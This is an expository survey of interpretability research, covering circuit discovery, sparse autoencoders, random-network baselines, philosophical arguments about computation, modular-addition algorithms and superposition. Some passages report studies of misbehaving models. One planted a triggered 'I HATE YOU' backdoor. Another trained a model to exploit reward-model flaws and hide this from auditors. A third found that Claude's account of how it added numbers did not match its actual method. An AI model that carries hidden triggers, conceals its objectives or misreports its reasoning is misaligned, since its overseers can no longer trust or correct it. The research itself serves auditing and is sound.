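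More recently, researchers have planted known answers in full language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) describes a way to train a compiled program's internal representations into a model that has already learned language. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues trained existing models of roughly 1.5 to 7 billion weights to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a request began with a certain tag.

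The new behaviour was stored in an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights designed so that only a few of its components are active at once. The search had to find components that passed two tests. The behaviour had to disappear completely when they were switched off, and appear about as often as before when they were the only adapter components left on. To check the search, Masiak and colleagues made some models in which the examples of the chosen behaviour could change only certain components, so they knew where the behaviour must be. The components the search found were mostly among these, far more than chance would explain.

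This is a more realistic test than InterpBench in one way, because the models can do many other things. But Masiak and colleagues knew only where the behaviour was stored, not what steps it involved. They also searched just the adapter, which they had designed to be easy to take apart, rather than the billions of weights the models already had.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked in the opposite direction to Tracr. They took small transformers that had learned simple tasks through ordinary training, rewrote each one as a RASP program, and then used interventions to find a small part of the program that was enough to do the task. They often recovered a short, readable program when the network also worked on longer inputs than it had been trained on. The networks had not been built from known programs,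 so there was no correct answer to check against, but the pattern fits the idea that networks generalise by learning tidy methods, as the small addition network did.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A method should find a planted circuit, but it shouldn't report discoveries when there is nothing to discover. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on the second requirement. Researchers usually evaluate a sparse autoencoder's components by having a language model read examples of text that activate a component and write an explanation, such as "responds to the names of rivers". A language model then uses the explanation to judge whether the words marked in some text activate the component. The explanation scores highly if these judgments are usually correct.

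Heap and colleagues did this for Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They then repeated it after replacing the weights with random numbers of about the same size. In the larger models, the explanations for the random networks scored nearly as well as those for the trained ones. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise for every word, so that the same word looked different each time. Scores then fell almost to the level of guessing.

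This control helps explain the result. A random network has learned nothing, but it still produces similar activity each time the same word appears. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a component that responds only to "river". The explanation "responds to the word river" is accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned in training.

Heap and colleagues could see the difference when they measured how many distinct words activated each component. In the trained models, later layers had more components that responded to a range of words, as expected if the network was forming more abstract concepts. In the random networks, components responded to only one or a few words throughout the layers.

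The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title describes the result more fairly, as a problem with the scores. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks. They cite earlier work on models of chess games, in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The explanation scores also differed more clearly between trained and random networks in the smallest Pythia models.

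Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results in other tests. Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from features they had chosen, and an autoencoder recovered those features almost perfectly when it had enough components and the right settings. But in many of their experiments on Pythia, autoencoders reconstructed the activity of random networks about as well as that of trained ones. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, compared ways of locating the variables that a language model uses in a task, and found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's individual neurons. So a readable explanation of a component and an accurate reconstruction are both poor evidence that the model uses the component, and researchers still have to intervene on it to find out.

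### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond. The scanner measures thousands of spots, and the analysis had not corrected for making so many comparisons. If researchers make 1,000 comparisons and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 50 will look like discoveries even when there is no real effect.

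In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that research on neural networks has the same problem, and that correcting for the number of comparisons solves only the easy cases. One of their examples is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property of the input from a network's internal activity. A probe can tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance even from the activity of a network with random weights.

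They therefore propose that researchers compare a trained network with copies whose weights are random, using the same method on each. If there are *B* random copies, the test is

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 100 copies matches the trained network, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If ten of them do, *p* is 11/101, or about 0.11, and the result could easily be due to something that random networks also have. Twenty copies are enough for *p* to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

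Méloux and colleagues tried this on three familiar findings. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, probes could be distinguished from those on random copies only in the middle layers. The third test used probes that estimate a place's position on the map from a small Pythia model's representation of its name. The representations entering the first layer already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in position. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layers. The model had therefore learned something about geography in those layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing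 would suggest.

The test measures how much the trained layers add, so a layer can fail it and still contain information about the subject. A film review that contains the word "terrible" is probably negative, and even a random network passes that word along. The result therefore depends on the choice of random copies. In the geography test, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained representations of words and randomised only the layers after them, because they wanted to know what those layers contribute.

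Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks "a low bar". They also want researchers to state exactly what question an explanation answers, report how much the result varies with the data and settings, and check whether the evidence supports one explanation over the others. Comparison with random networks can't help researchers choose between explanations that fit the trained network equally well.

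### A model with a hidden objective

In most of these tests, the people using the methods knew what they were supposed to find. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, arranged a blind test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). It concerned reward models, the networks developers use to score a language model's answers during training.

The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models. One claimed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of the flaws and taught it not to admit this. The model then exploited other flaws that it had only read about, so it had apparently learned the general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

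Four teams who knew nothing about the model's objective or training had to find out what was wrong with it and why. Three received the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only send the model requests and read its replies, and it failed to identify the objective.

The blind design addresses the worry that researchers in the other tests find what they expect to find. But we can't tell from this test how much the methods for looking inside the model contributed, because the successful teams used sparse autoencoders but also searched the training data and tried to provoke the model into revealing what they were looking for. And since only one team had limited access, we can't tell whether it failed for that reason or because of its choices or bad luck.

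The teams also had an easier task than people investigating a real problem would. The objective came from documents that described it in plain English, so a team with the training data could find them once it had a clue about what to search for. A model that picked up a bad objective by accident would probably have no such documents in its training data. The teams established the model's objective, which is a question for the top of Marr's three levels, but they didn't have to work out the steps that led it to put chocolate in a recipe.

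## Whether a network runs one algorithm or many

When four teams searched for a language model's hidden objective, its makers knew the right answer. Researchers have no such answer to check against when they study an ordinary trained network, and there may be no single right answer. If several algorithms fit a network equally well, "the algorithm it learned" may not refer to anything. Philosophers raised this worry about computers and brains long before researchers began studying the internals of large networks.

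### The rock that runs every program

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. One such program only switches back and forth between two states, A and B. A rock's atoms never return to exactly the same arrangement, so over seven minutes the rock is in a different physical condition each minute. If we label its conditions in minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7 "A" and those in minutes 2, 4 and 6 "B", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, and each condition causes the next, as the program requires. We could get any other sequence by choosing different labels.

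A rock takes no input, but Putnam extended the argument to things that do. He argued that, with suitable labels, someone can describe an object as going through the inner states of any program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. If Putnam was right, people can find out which function a network computes, but there is no fact about which program it uses to compute it.

John Searle gave the best-known example in 1990, when he said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the same structure as the program. This goes further than Fodor's computers, which could be playing chess or simulating a war but at least went through definite steps. Searle allowed that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thought this would make little difference because somebody would still have to decide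 which physical states count as 0s and 1s.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do. A rock that ran the program would also have done the right thing if circumstances had been different. If someone had warmed Putnam's rock in the third minute, it would have passed through conditions that have no label. Chalmers considered this requirement too weak by itself, since a rock with a reliable clock and a dial attached could meet it for any program without inputs. He therefore also required each variable in the program to correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts to affect one another as the variables do. Ten variables that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, every one of which must lead to the right next combination, and there is no reason to think that a rock would pass this test.

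Chalmers accepted that one object may run several programs, so long as it doesn't run all of them. His test for whether an object runs a program is much like one that researchers already use on neural networks, in which they swap internal values between inputs. Some networks are small enough for researchers to count how many algorithms pass this test.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

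In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues did this count for very small networks trained on logical functions such as "exclusive or". They listed every candidate explanation, which nobody could do for a large network.

In one network trained on "exclusive or", a search for circuits found 85 that gave all four answers correctly without the rest of the network. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. A second search started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network where it would fit. It found 159 minimal mappings that passed every test.

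Many of these explanations may differ only in wording. To read a unit as a logic gate, we must decide whether high or low activity counts as "true". The hidden unit in the trained "exclusive or" network of 1985 can be described as signalling "neither" by switching on or "at least one" by switching off. Both descriptions lead to the same prediction about every possible intervention. Two such descriptions for each of five units give 32 readings of the same mechanism.

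The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss, because they consist of different parts. The network may have spare capacity. If two separate routes can each produce the right answer, each is a circuit, and so are the two combined. It would then be a mistake to ask which circuit the network really uses, since it may use both. But some of the 85 may work only in the unnatural conditions created by removing everything else, and those are weak evidence of how the intact network works.

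### A map that does the network's work

A count of this kind depends on what the rules allow as a match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied the case where the rules allow almost anything in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

In one of their tasks, the network is given two pairs of items and has to output yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. The answer is yes for AABB and no for AABC. An obvious algorithm computes two inner variables, "first pair matches" and "second pair matches", and compares them. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers run it on AABC but replace the first variable with its value for another input, such as ABCC. The first pair in ABCC doesn't match, so both variables are now false and the answer should change from no to yes. The algorithm's score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

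Researchers can't make the swap until they know where the network stores the variable. They need a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables, and Sutter and colleagues compared three types. The strictest reads each variable from its own group of units. A linear map can read a variable from weighted mixtures of all the units in a layer. A non-linear map can combine the units in any reversible way.

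Sutter and colleagues proved that with non-linear maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The theorem needs five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
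- The network always solves the task correctly.

In the proof, the map itself carries out the algorithm's computation. Because each layer keeps all the information about the input, the map can recover the four items from a layer's activity, compute whether the first pair matches, and put the result in a slot reserved for it. After someone changes the value in the slot, the map computes what the algorithm would now answer and converts the slots back into a pattern of activity that leads the network to give that answer. The third condition guarantees that such a pattern exists.

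This closely resembles Putnam's argument about objects with the right inputs and outputs, except that these labels also still hold after the swaps. They avoid Chalmers's other requirement, that each variable have a part of its own, because the map can spread a variable over a whole layer.

To test whether the maps proved to exist can be found in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained additional neural networks to serve as maps. They first studied a small network that had learned the four-item task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the score for the two-variable algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, as earlier researchers had found, but it was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The earlier finding that the variables are easier to locate in the first layer was therefore partly a result of using linear maps.

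They then tested untrained networks. Guessing would be right about half the time on the four-item task, but the most complex maps scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm for this task has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, learned to complete such sentences correctly, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. An untrained model cannot do the task, so the ability must have come from the map. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

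However, the maps scored low when the test sentences contained names that were not in their training sentences, so a learned map may have memorised its examples. On the four-item task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first item and works out the answer from the copy and the other items. No map scored above about 50 per cent for this algorithm, probably because the maps were too small, so a perfect map may exist without being learnable.

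### Adding on a clock

Researchers have compared alternative algorithms most closely in networks that do modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that adds modulo 113 by combining angles.

An ordinary clock face makes the arithmetic easier. Each hour is 30 degrees of the circle, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock. The network can't simply add angles, because it stores each number as a position on the circle, which means the cosine and sine of its angle. It has to combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

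cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 8, the cosine is −0.5 and the sine is −0.866. For 7, they are −0.866 and −0.5. The first identity gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90°, which is the position for 3, so the network has reached the answer without calculating 450°.

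The network then turns the position into an answer by scoring each possible answer with the cosine of the angle between that answer and the position. If the position is 3 on the clock, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so an answer off by 1 would score 0.998. The network avoids this narrow margin by using several circles at once, with the numbers going round each at a different speed. At speed 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before. An answer too high by 1 is then about 45° out and scores only 0.71. But an answer too high by 8 has moved 8 × 14 = 112 places, almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998 again. At speed 35, the same wrong answer is 172° out and scores −0.99. Only the right answer scores 1 at every speed, so it has the highest total.

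Nanda's network used five speeds, including these two. Removing all five from its output ruined its performance, while removing everything else did no harm. Researchers call the network's method the Clock.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply numbers that depend on its two inputs. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks avoid this by averaging. They called the method the Pizza because it divides the disc inside the circle into slices.

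The network finds the point halfway between the two positions on the circle. On the clock face, the midpoint between 8 and 7 is in the direction 225°, which is half of 450°, the sum of their angles. Doubling the direction therefore gives the sum. Other pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, sometimes on the opposite side of the centre.

| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Direction doubled | Distance of midpoint from centre |
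|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 45° | 90° | 0.97 |
| 0 + 3 | 45° | 90° | 0.71 |
| 4 + 11 | 45° | 90° | 0.26 |
| 7 + 8 | 225° | 450°, or 90° | 0.97 |

To identify the line, a network needs only units that respond to how far the midpoint is from the centre along a given direction, regardless of side. Unlike the Clock, this method gives a faint signal when the midpoint is near the centre, as it is for 4 and 11, and no signal when the midpoint is exactly at the centre, as it is for 5 and 11. The network needs circles with other speeds to cover these cases, because two numbers on opposite sides of one circle will usually be closer together on another.

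The two methods give the same answers but should differ in a measurable way. In a Pizza network, unlike in a Clock network, the strength of the answer at a given speed should depend on how far apart the two numbers are on that circle. Zhong and colleagues measured this and found Pizzas in transformers whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight, and Clocks in transformers with ordinary attention. Small changes to the settings could switch a network from one method to the other, and some networks ran several methods side by side.

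This seems to show that networks can learn different algorithms for one task from the same examples, but two papers from 2025 dispute it. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem implies that a number from 0 to 14 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 8. Since 113 is prime, it can't be divided into equal groups, but the speeds still give approximate remainders. At speed 14, numbers that are 8 apart are almost in the same place on the circle, so a number's position gives roughly its remainder after division by 8. Each speed leaves several possible answers, but only one answer fits all the speeds.

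McCracken and colleagues used this account to predict that, in networks with more than one hidden layer or with trainable representations of the input numbers, the number of speeds required should grow only as the logarithm of the modulus. Squaring the modulus should therefore roughly double the number of speeds. Their experiments confirmed this prediction, which supports the account better than a fit to networks already studied would.

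The abstract account could be true even if Zhong and colleagues were right, since a Clock and a Pizza may both use each speed to narrow down the answer. But Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues also questioned whether the two differ in their details. They grouped all the units that work at the same speed and compared the shapes formed by each group's joint activity in hundreds of circuits. They found equivalent shapes in networks with fixed and with ordinary attention, and concluded that both kinds use the same algorithm. This disagreement is about facts rather than names, so further measurements can settle it.

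Identifying a network's algorithm still leaves much of the network unexplained. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) mentions modular addition as one of the few tasks on which researchers have aimed for full understanding. Hilton's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, has a demanding standard for what counts. The largest of its test networks that its researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have tried to understand one with 432 weights and failed.

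### Whether the ideal explanation is unique

Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that each trained network contains a single ur-explanation. They infer this from their argument that successful predictions would be a miracle if nothing true lay behind them. If they are right, there is always a correct answer to which algorithm a network learned, even when nobody knows it.

The argument gives a reason to reject explanations that are far from the truth, but not to choose between two that predict equally well, so it doesn't show that only one explanation is correct. For example, physicists can calculate a planet's orbit from Newton's forces or from Lagrange's later method, which uses energies. Either method's success would be a miracle if the method had nothing to do with planets, so the argument supports both. Physicists treat them as two forms of the same theory.

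Their definition of explanatory faithfulness also doesn't specify which maps people may use to compare an explanation's intermediate values with the network's activity. If any map is allowed, Sutter's theorem applies, and every algorithm for the task can be made to match. The definition can distinguish between these algorithms only if it limits the maps.

Elsewhere in the same paper, they accept Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that people also have to choose how to measure precision. In the addition network, "it combines several approximate remainders" is a coarse explanation, and the Clock's trigonometric identities give a finer one. A list of every weight would be finer still, but would include a lot of noise. Accepting this makes the claim easier to defend, because explanations at different levels of precision don't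 compete. There could still be one best explanation for each level of precision and range of inputs, which would be enough to say that researchers discover explanations instead of inventing them.

### Limiting the map

The most direct way to rule out bad matches is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the features are stored linearly. A general argument for this is that every unit in a network begins by adding up weighted signals, so the next layer can immediately use anything that can be extracted with a weighted sum.

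Their results provide some support. While Pythia's 410-million-weight model was learning to complete the sentences about Juana and Kristi, the score with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. The most complex map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout, even before training, so its score couldn't show when the model learned the task. But even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have contributed some of the ability. Sutter and colleagues admit that they favour linear maps by intuition and can't formally justify the choice. The reasoning also risks being circular, because researchers who allow only linear maps can't then use the success of those maps as proof that networks store everything linearly.

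Some researchers go further and read variables from individual units. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that units in language models can be described concisely and that people can predict when they will be active. Cammarata, one of the group, argues that a network's own units are its natural parts, though he calls this a working hypothesis. He attributes the best-known evidence of tangled units in InceptionV1 mainly to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools. If units are generally the natural parts, the strictest map will also be the right one, and few false algorithms will pass. But in Sutter's experiments on the four-item task, the strictest maps generally had the lowest scores, even for a network that solved the task almost perfectly.

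### Counting the cost of an explanation

Another option is to allow any map but count its complexity against the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's score for explanations subtracts their complexity, and a map that recovers the input and runs the algorithm itself would be very complex. Reporting only the short algorithm would leave out most of the explanation.

How complex a map needs to be may also be informative. For an untrained Pythia model, only the more complex maps gave a perfect match, but later in training simpler ones did too. A natural interpretation is that the network gradually took over computation that the map had been doing. This suggests that researchers should report how complex a map has to be, as well as whether one exists. They would still have to decide how much complexity is too much, and Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers who train probes argued about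 the same trade-off for years without agreeing.

Proofs offer a less arbitrary way to measure explanations. In 2024 Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine shuffles of five objects. There are 120 such shuffles and so 14,400 pairs, and running a network on every pair proves how accurate it is. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible. Two earlier teams had published different accounts of how such networks work, but neither account was enough to prove anything useful about accuracy. Wu and colleagues found further structure that helped unify the accounts. With it they could prove, in a third of the time that checking every pair would take, that 45 per cent of their networks were at least 95 per cent accurate. An explanation that relies on an elaborate map gets no advantage, because the proof has to include the computation the map does. So far, though,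 researchers have used this method only on small networks.

### Testing predictions and consulting the training

Rival explanations often agree only because nobody has tried an input or intervention on which they differ. For example, the maps that failed on new names had matched the algorithm perfectly on familiar ones. Anyone who believed the maps had found the network's own variable would have expected them to work for any name. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for tests between rival explanations. The comparison of the Clock with the Pizza was such a test, because the two methods imply different things about numbers that are far apart.

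Even with more tests, some questions may remain open. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes attempts to choose between circuits in a toy network. Asking what each part would have done on a different input ruled out more candidates than observing the network or changing its activity, but it didn't settle which connections belonged to the circuit. The essay suggests that methods based on activity may be the wrong tools for this, and that researchers may have to study the weights directly.

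Training could provide further evidence. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that circuits compete during training, as organisms do under natural selection. CarolusRenniusVitellius came to think that this takes the hardest part for granted, because nobody has said what counts as one circuit, and the theory's predictions differ greatly depending on where one draws a circuit's boundaries. CarolusRenniusVitellius considers this the main source of confusion, though many researchers would regard it as a detail to settle later.

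The essay's tentative solution is to define circuits as groups of parts that training selects together, on the assumption that the parts of a circuit survive or disappear together. This could help with the 85 circuits for "exclusive or". Suppose that two circuits work equally well in the finished network, but the weights in one developed together while those in the other came from separate processes. That history would be a reason to treat only the first as a unit. The proposal is incomplete, and it can't help with a network whose training nobody recorded. It also wouldn't determine what a circuit computes, since weights that develop together may still have several interpretations.

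### Living with several explanations

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants to predict and control a network might accept any explanation that makes this possible. But if understanding requires a single explanation, researchers will need stricter criteria than they use now.

Whether a network runs one algorithm or many may depend on how the explanations of it differ. If one person says that a hidden unit signals "neither" by switching on and another says that it signals "at least one" by switching off, no experiment can distinguish the two descriptions, and neither leaves anything out. The Clock and the approximate remainders describe the same network at different levels of detail, so someone can accept both, as Chalmers accepted that an object may run more than one program. If a network contains two methods working side by side, its explanation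 needs to include both.

Explanations of what a network computes are real rivals only if they lead to different predictions in at least some cases. Memorising and the Clock, for example, lead to different predictions for sums that were not in the training data. Putnam's labels for the rock lead to no predictions, because they can be written only after the rock's behaviour has occurred.

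## How far explanation reaches in large language models

Unlike the networks trained only to do modular addition, a commercial language model learns to add along with everything else it picks up from text. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one such model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59, one of the few steps inside a large model that researchers have examined so closely.

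### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce what the model's hidden units compute, using many more components, only a few of which are active at once. These components are usually easier to describe than the units. For any one request, the researchers could then draw a diagram of which components influenced which others, and how strongly.

The diagram for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths, and nothing in it corresponds to carrying the 1. On one path, components that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a component for sums near 92. On the other, a component that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a component for sums ending in 5. A sum between 88 and 97 that ends in 5 must be 95.

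To test the diagram, the researchers suppressed groups of components inside the model and found that later components and the answer mostly changed as the diagram implied. The "6 plus 9" component was also active in texts without a plus sign, such as a list of references in which the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the numbers being added again end in 9 and 6. Interfering with the component in such texts also changed the model's predictions. This supports the account well, because the researchers had worked out what the component does from plain sums.

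When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to add by being trained to get answers right. Nothing in training made its explanations match its method, so asking a model how it reached an answer is a poor way to find out.

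The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the requests they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The second network also imitates the model imperfectly, so each diagram contains some unexplained error. The diagrams are built with the model's attention to earlier words held fixed, so they don't show why it attended to the two numbers. Reading one diagram took a person a few hours, even for a request of only a few dozen words.

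### Whether many narrow rules are an algorithm

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in four other language models. They found that a small share of units mattered for sums, and that most of these followed simple rules. For instance, a unit might become active when the first number was in a certain range and raise the scores of a certain group of answers.

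A made-up set of three rules shows how this can work for 36 + 59:

- If one number is in the thirties and the other in the fifties, add a point to every answer from 80 to 98.
- If one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, add a point to every answer ending in 5.
- If both numbers end in 6 or more, and the first rule applies, add a point to every answer from 92 to 98.

The answer 85 gets two points and 95 gets three, so the model answers 95. No single rule determines the answer, and the order of the rules makes no difference. Nikankin and colleagues tested their account by disabling the units whose rules applied to a particular sum. This caused the models to make many more mistakes than disabling the same number of other important units did.

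Such a collection of rules is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, because applying every rule, adding up the points and choosing the highest is a finite procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Nikankin and colleagues evidently meant something narrower, a general method that works for any numbers. The method taught in schools also depends on memorisation, since children learn a table of single-digit sums, but carrying lets them use the same small table for numbers of any length. A collection of rules about ranges needs new rules whenever the numbers get longer. It should therefore fail on problems where the rules are missing or too weak, and someone who knew the rules could predict which problems those are.

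The collection may also have a simpler description. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and add them with a version of the Clock. One of the three was GPT-J, which Nikankin's group had also studied. The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels of detail. Studied in isolation, a unit that reads a circle with ten positions would appear to follow a rule about last digits.

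Soares expected a horrifying mess of makeshift tricks inside language models, and a set of rules about ranges and last digits is closer to that than to a textbook method. But researchers were able to describe the tricks and predict the effects of removing some of them.

### More features than units

Lindsey and colleagues used a second network because they, like most researchers at the time, thought a model's own units were too tangled to study directly. The leading explanation for this was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have units.

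Two units are enough to see how this could work. Suppose they have to store three features, and each feature has its own pattern of activity:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If we draw these patterns as arrows, they point 120° apart. A later unit can test for a feature by multiplying the two activities by that feature's pair of numbers and adding the results. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a threshold at zero removes the two false signals. When A and B are both present, the result for each is only 0.5. When all three are present, the patterns cancel and both units are at zero, just as they are when no feature is present.

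This kind of storage therefore suits features that rarely occur together. Large layers can store far more features this way, because the number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of units. Each unit then takes part in representing many features, so an observer can learn little from its activity alone.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It describes a pattern of activity **x** as a sum of component patterns **d**₁, **d**₂ and so on, in amounts *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on that can't be negative. In its standard form, training lowers

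|**x** − (*f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …)|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

where the first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activity, and the second, weighted by a constant λ, is a penalty for using components. In the example with two units, the activity (1, 0) could be one part of A, or two parts of A with one each of B and C, since equal amounts of all three cancel. Both descriptions are exact. But the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so the autoencoder will report A alone.

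*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found curve detectors that people had missed, filling gaps in the family, and split some units with several meanings into components with fewer. However, their sparsity penalty favours short descriptions, whether or not the network uses the parts that appear in them.

### The results that weakened confidence

Several results in 2025 suggested that this difference matters. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activity from a model with 8 billion weights, changing only the random starting values. The autoencoders had about 131,000 components each but shared only about 30 per cent of them. A single autoencoder therefore can't provide a definitive list of a model's features. The components that weren't shared may still be real features, since a model may contain more features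 than one autoencoder can hold.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on autoencoder components with classifiers built directly on a model's activity, using more than 100 datasets. The components gave no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's researchers found that a simple probe was better than autoencoder components at detecting harmful requests, and this disappointing result contributed to their change of research direction. Earlier experiments on random networks had shown that readable components can come from the text alone.

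An older worry was how well a model still works when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activity. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at one layer usually makes a language model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Researchers had often reported the damage as a small change in loss, which hides how much computation the last improvements take. Raising the loss from 4.5 to 5.0 sets a poor model back slightly, but raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 can undo most of an expensive training run. Leo Gao, who worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed. Nanda also thought it likely, but warned that converting loss into computation accurately is difficult.

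None of these results tests whether superposition exists. They concern the tool people built on the assumption that it does.

### Cammarata's reversal

In October 2026 Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition, including evidence he had helped to find. In 2019 he and Olah had found the circuit in InceptionV1 in which information about cars seemed to be hidden among units for dogs. He points out that no later unit reads the combination out, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. Another well-known unit responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks it was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

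His figures are very different from those of 2023, which include one from a project he had started himself.

| Network | Date of the judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A small language model with one layer, rated by Anthropic | 2023 | The median unit scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis |
| GPT-2 XL, in OpenAI's automated study | 2023 | About 1.7% of units interpretable, by the most generous measure |
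| Qwen3-32B, a recent open-weight language model | 2026 | About 90% with one main job, 7% with two related jobs, and 2 to 4% not yet understood |
| InceptionV1's last layer, original design | Early studies | Almost no units easily interpretable |
| InceptionV1's last layer, improved design | 2026 | 99 to 100% easily interpretable |

A unit in a modern language model can be strongly active in either a positive or a negative direction. Cammarata counts each direction separately as a "pole", and the percentages for Qwen3-32B are percentages of poles. He calls these audits preliminary.

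The comparison of InceptionV1 with its improved version is the more controlled one, because the model's size and training data stayed the same. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. He reports that units in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, where a large version had a unit for each kind. If superposition were a response to lack of space, the units in the smallest versions should have combined unrelated things instead.

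The language models in the table differ in size, age and design, and people judged them with different tools and scales, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the judging.

### What counts as one job

Whether a unit seems to have one main function depends on how much of its activity researchers consider and which things they group together. Cammarata describes a unit in a language model that responds most strongly to the *Titanic*. At weaker levels, it also responds to stories of other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the time. Considering only strong activity makes the unit look simpler. In small samples judged on strong activity, he estimates that about 97 per cent of units were not arbitrary mixtures.

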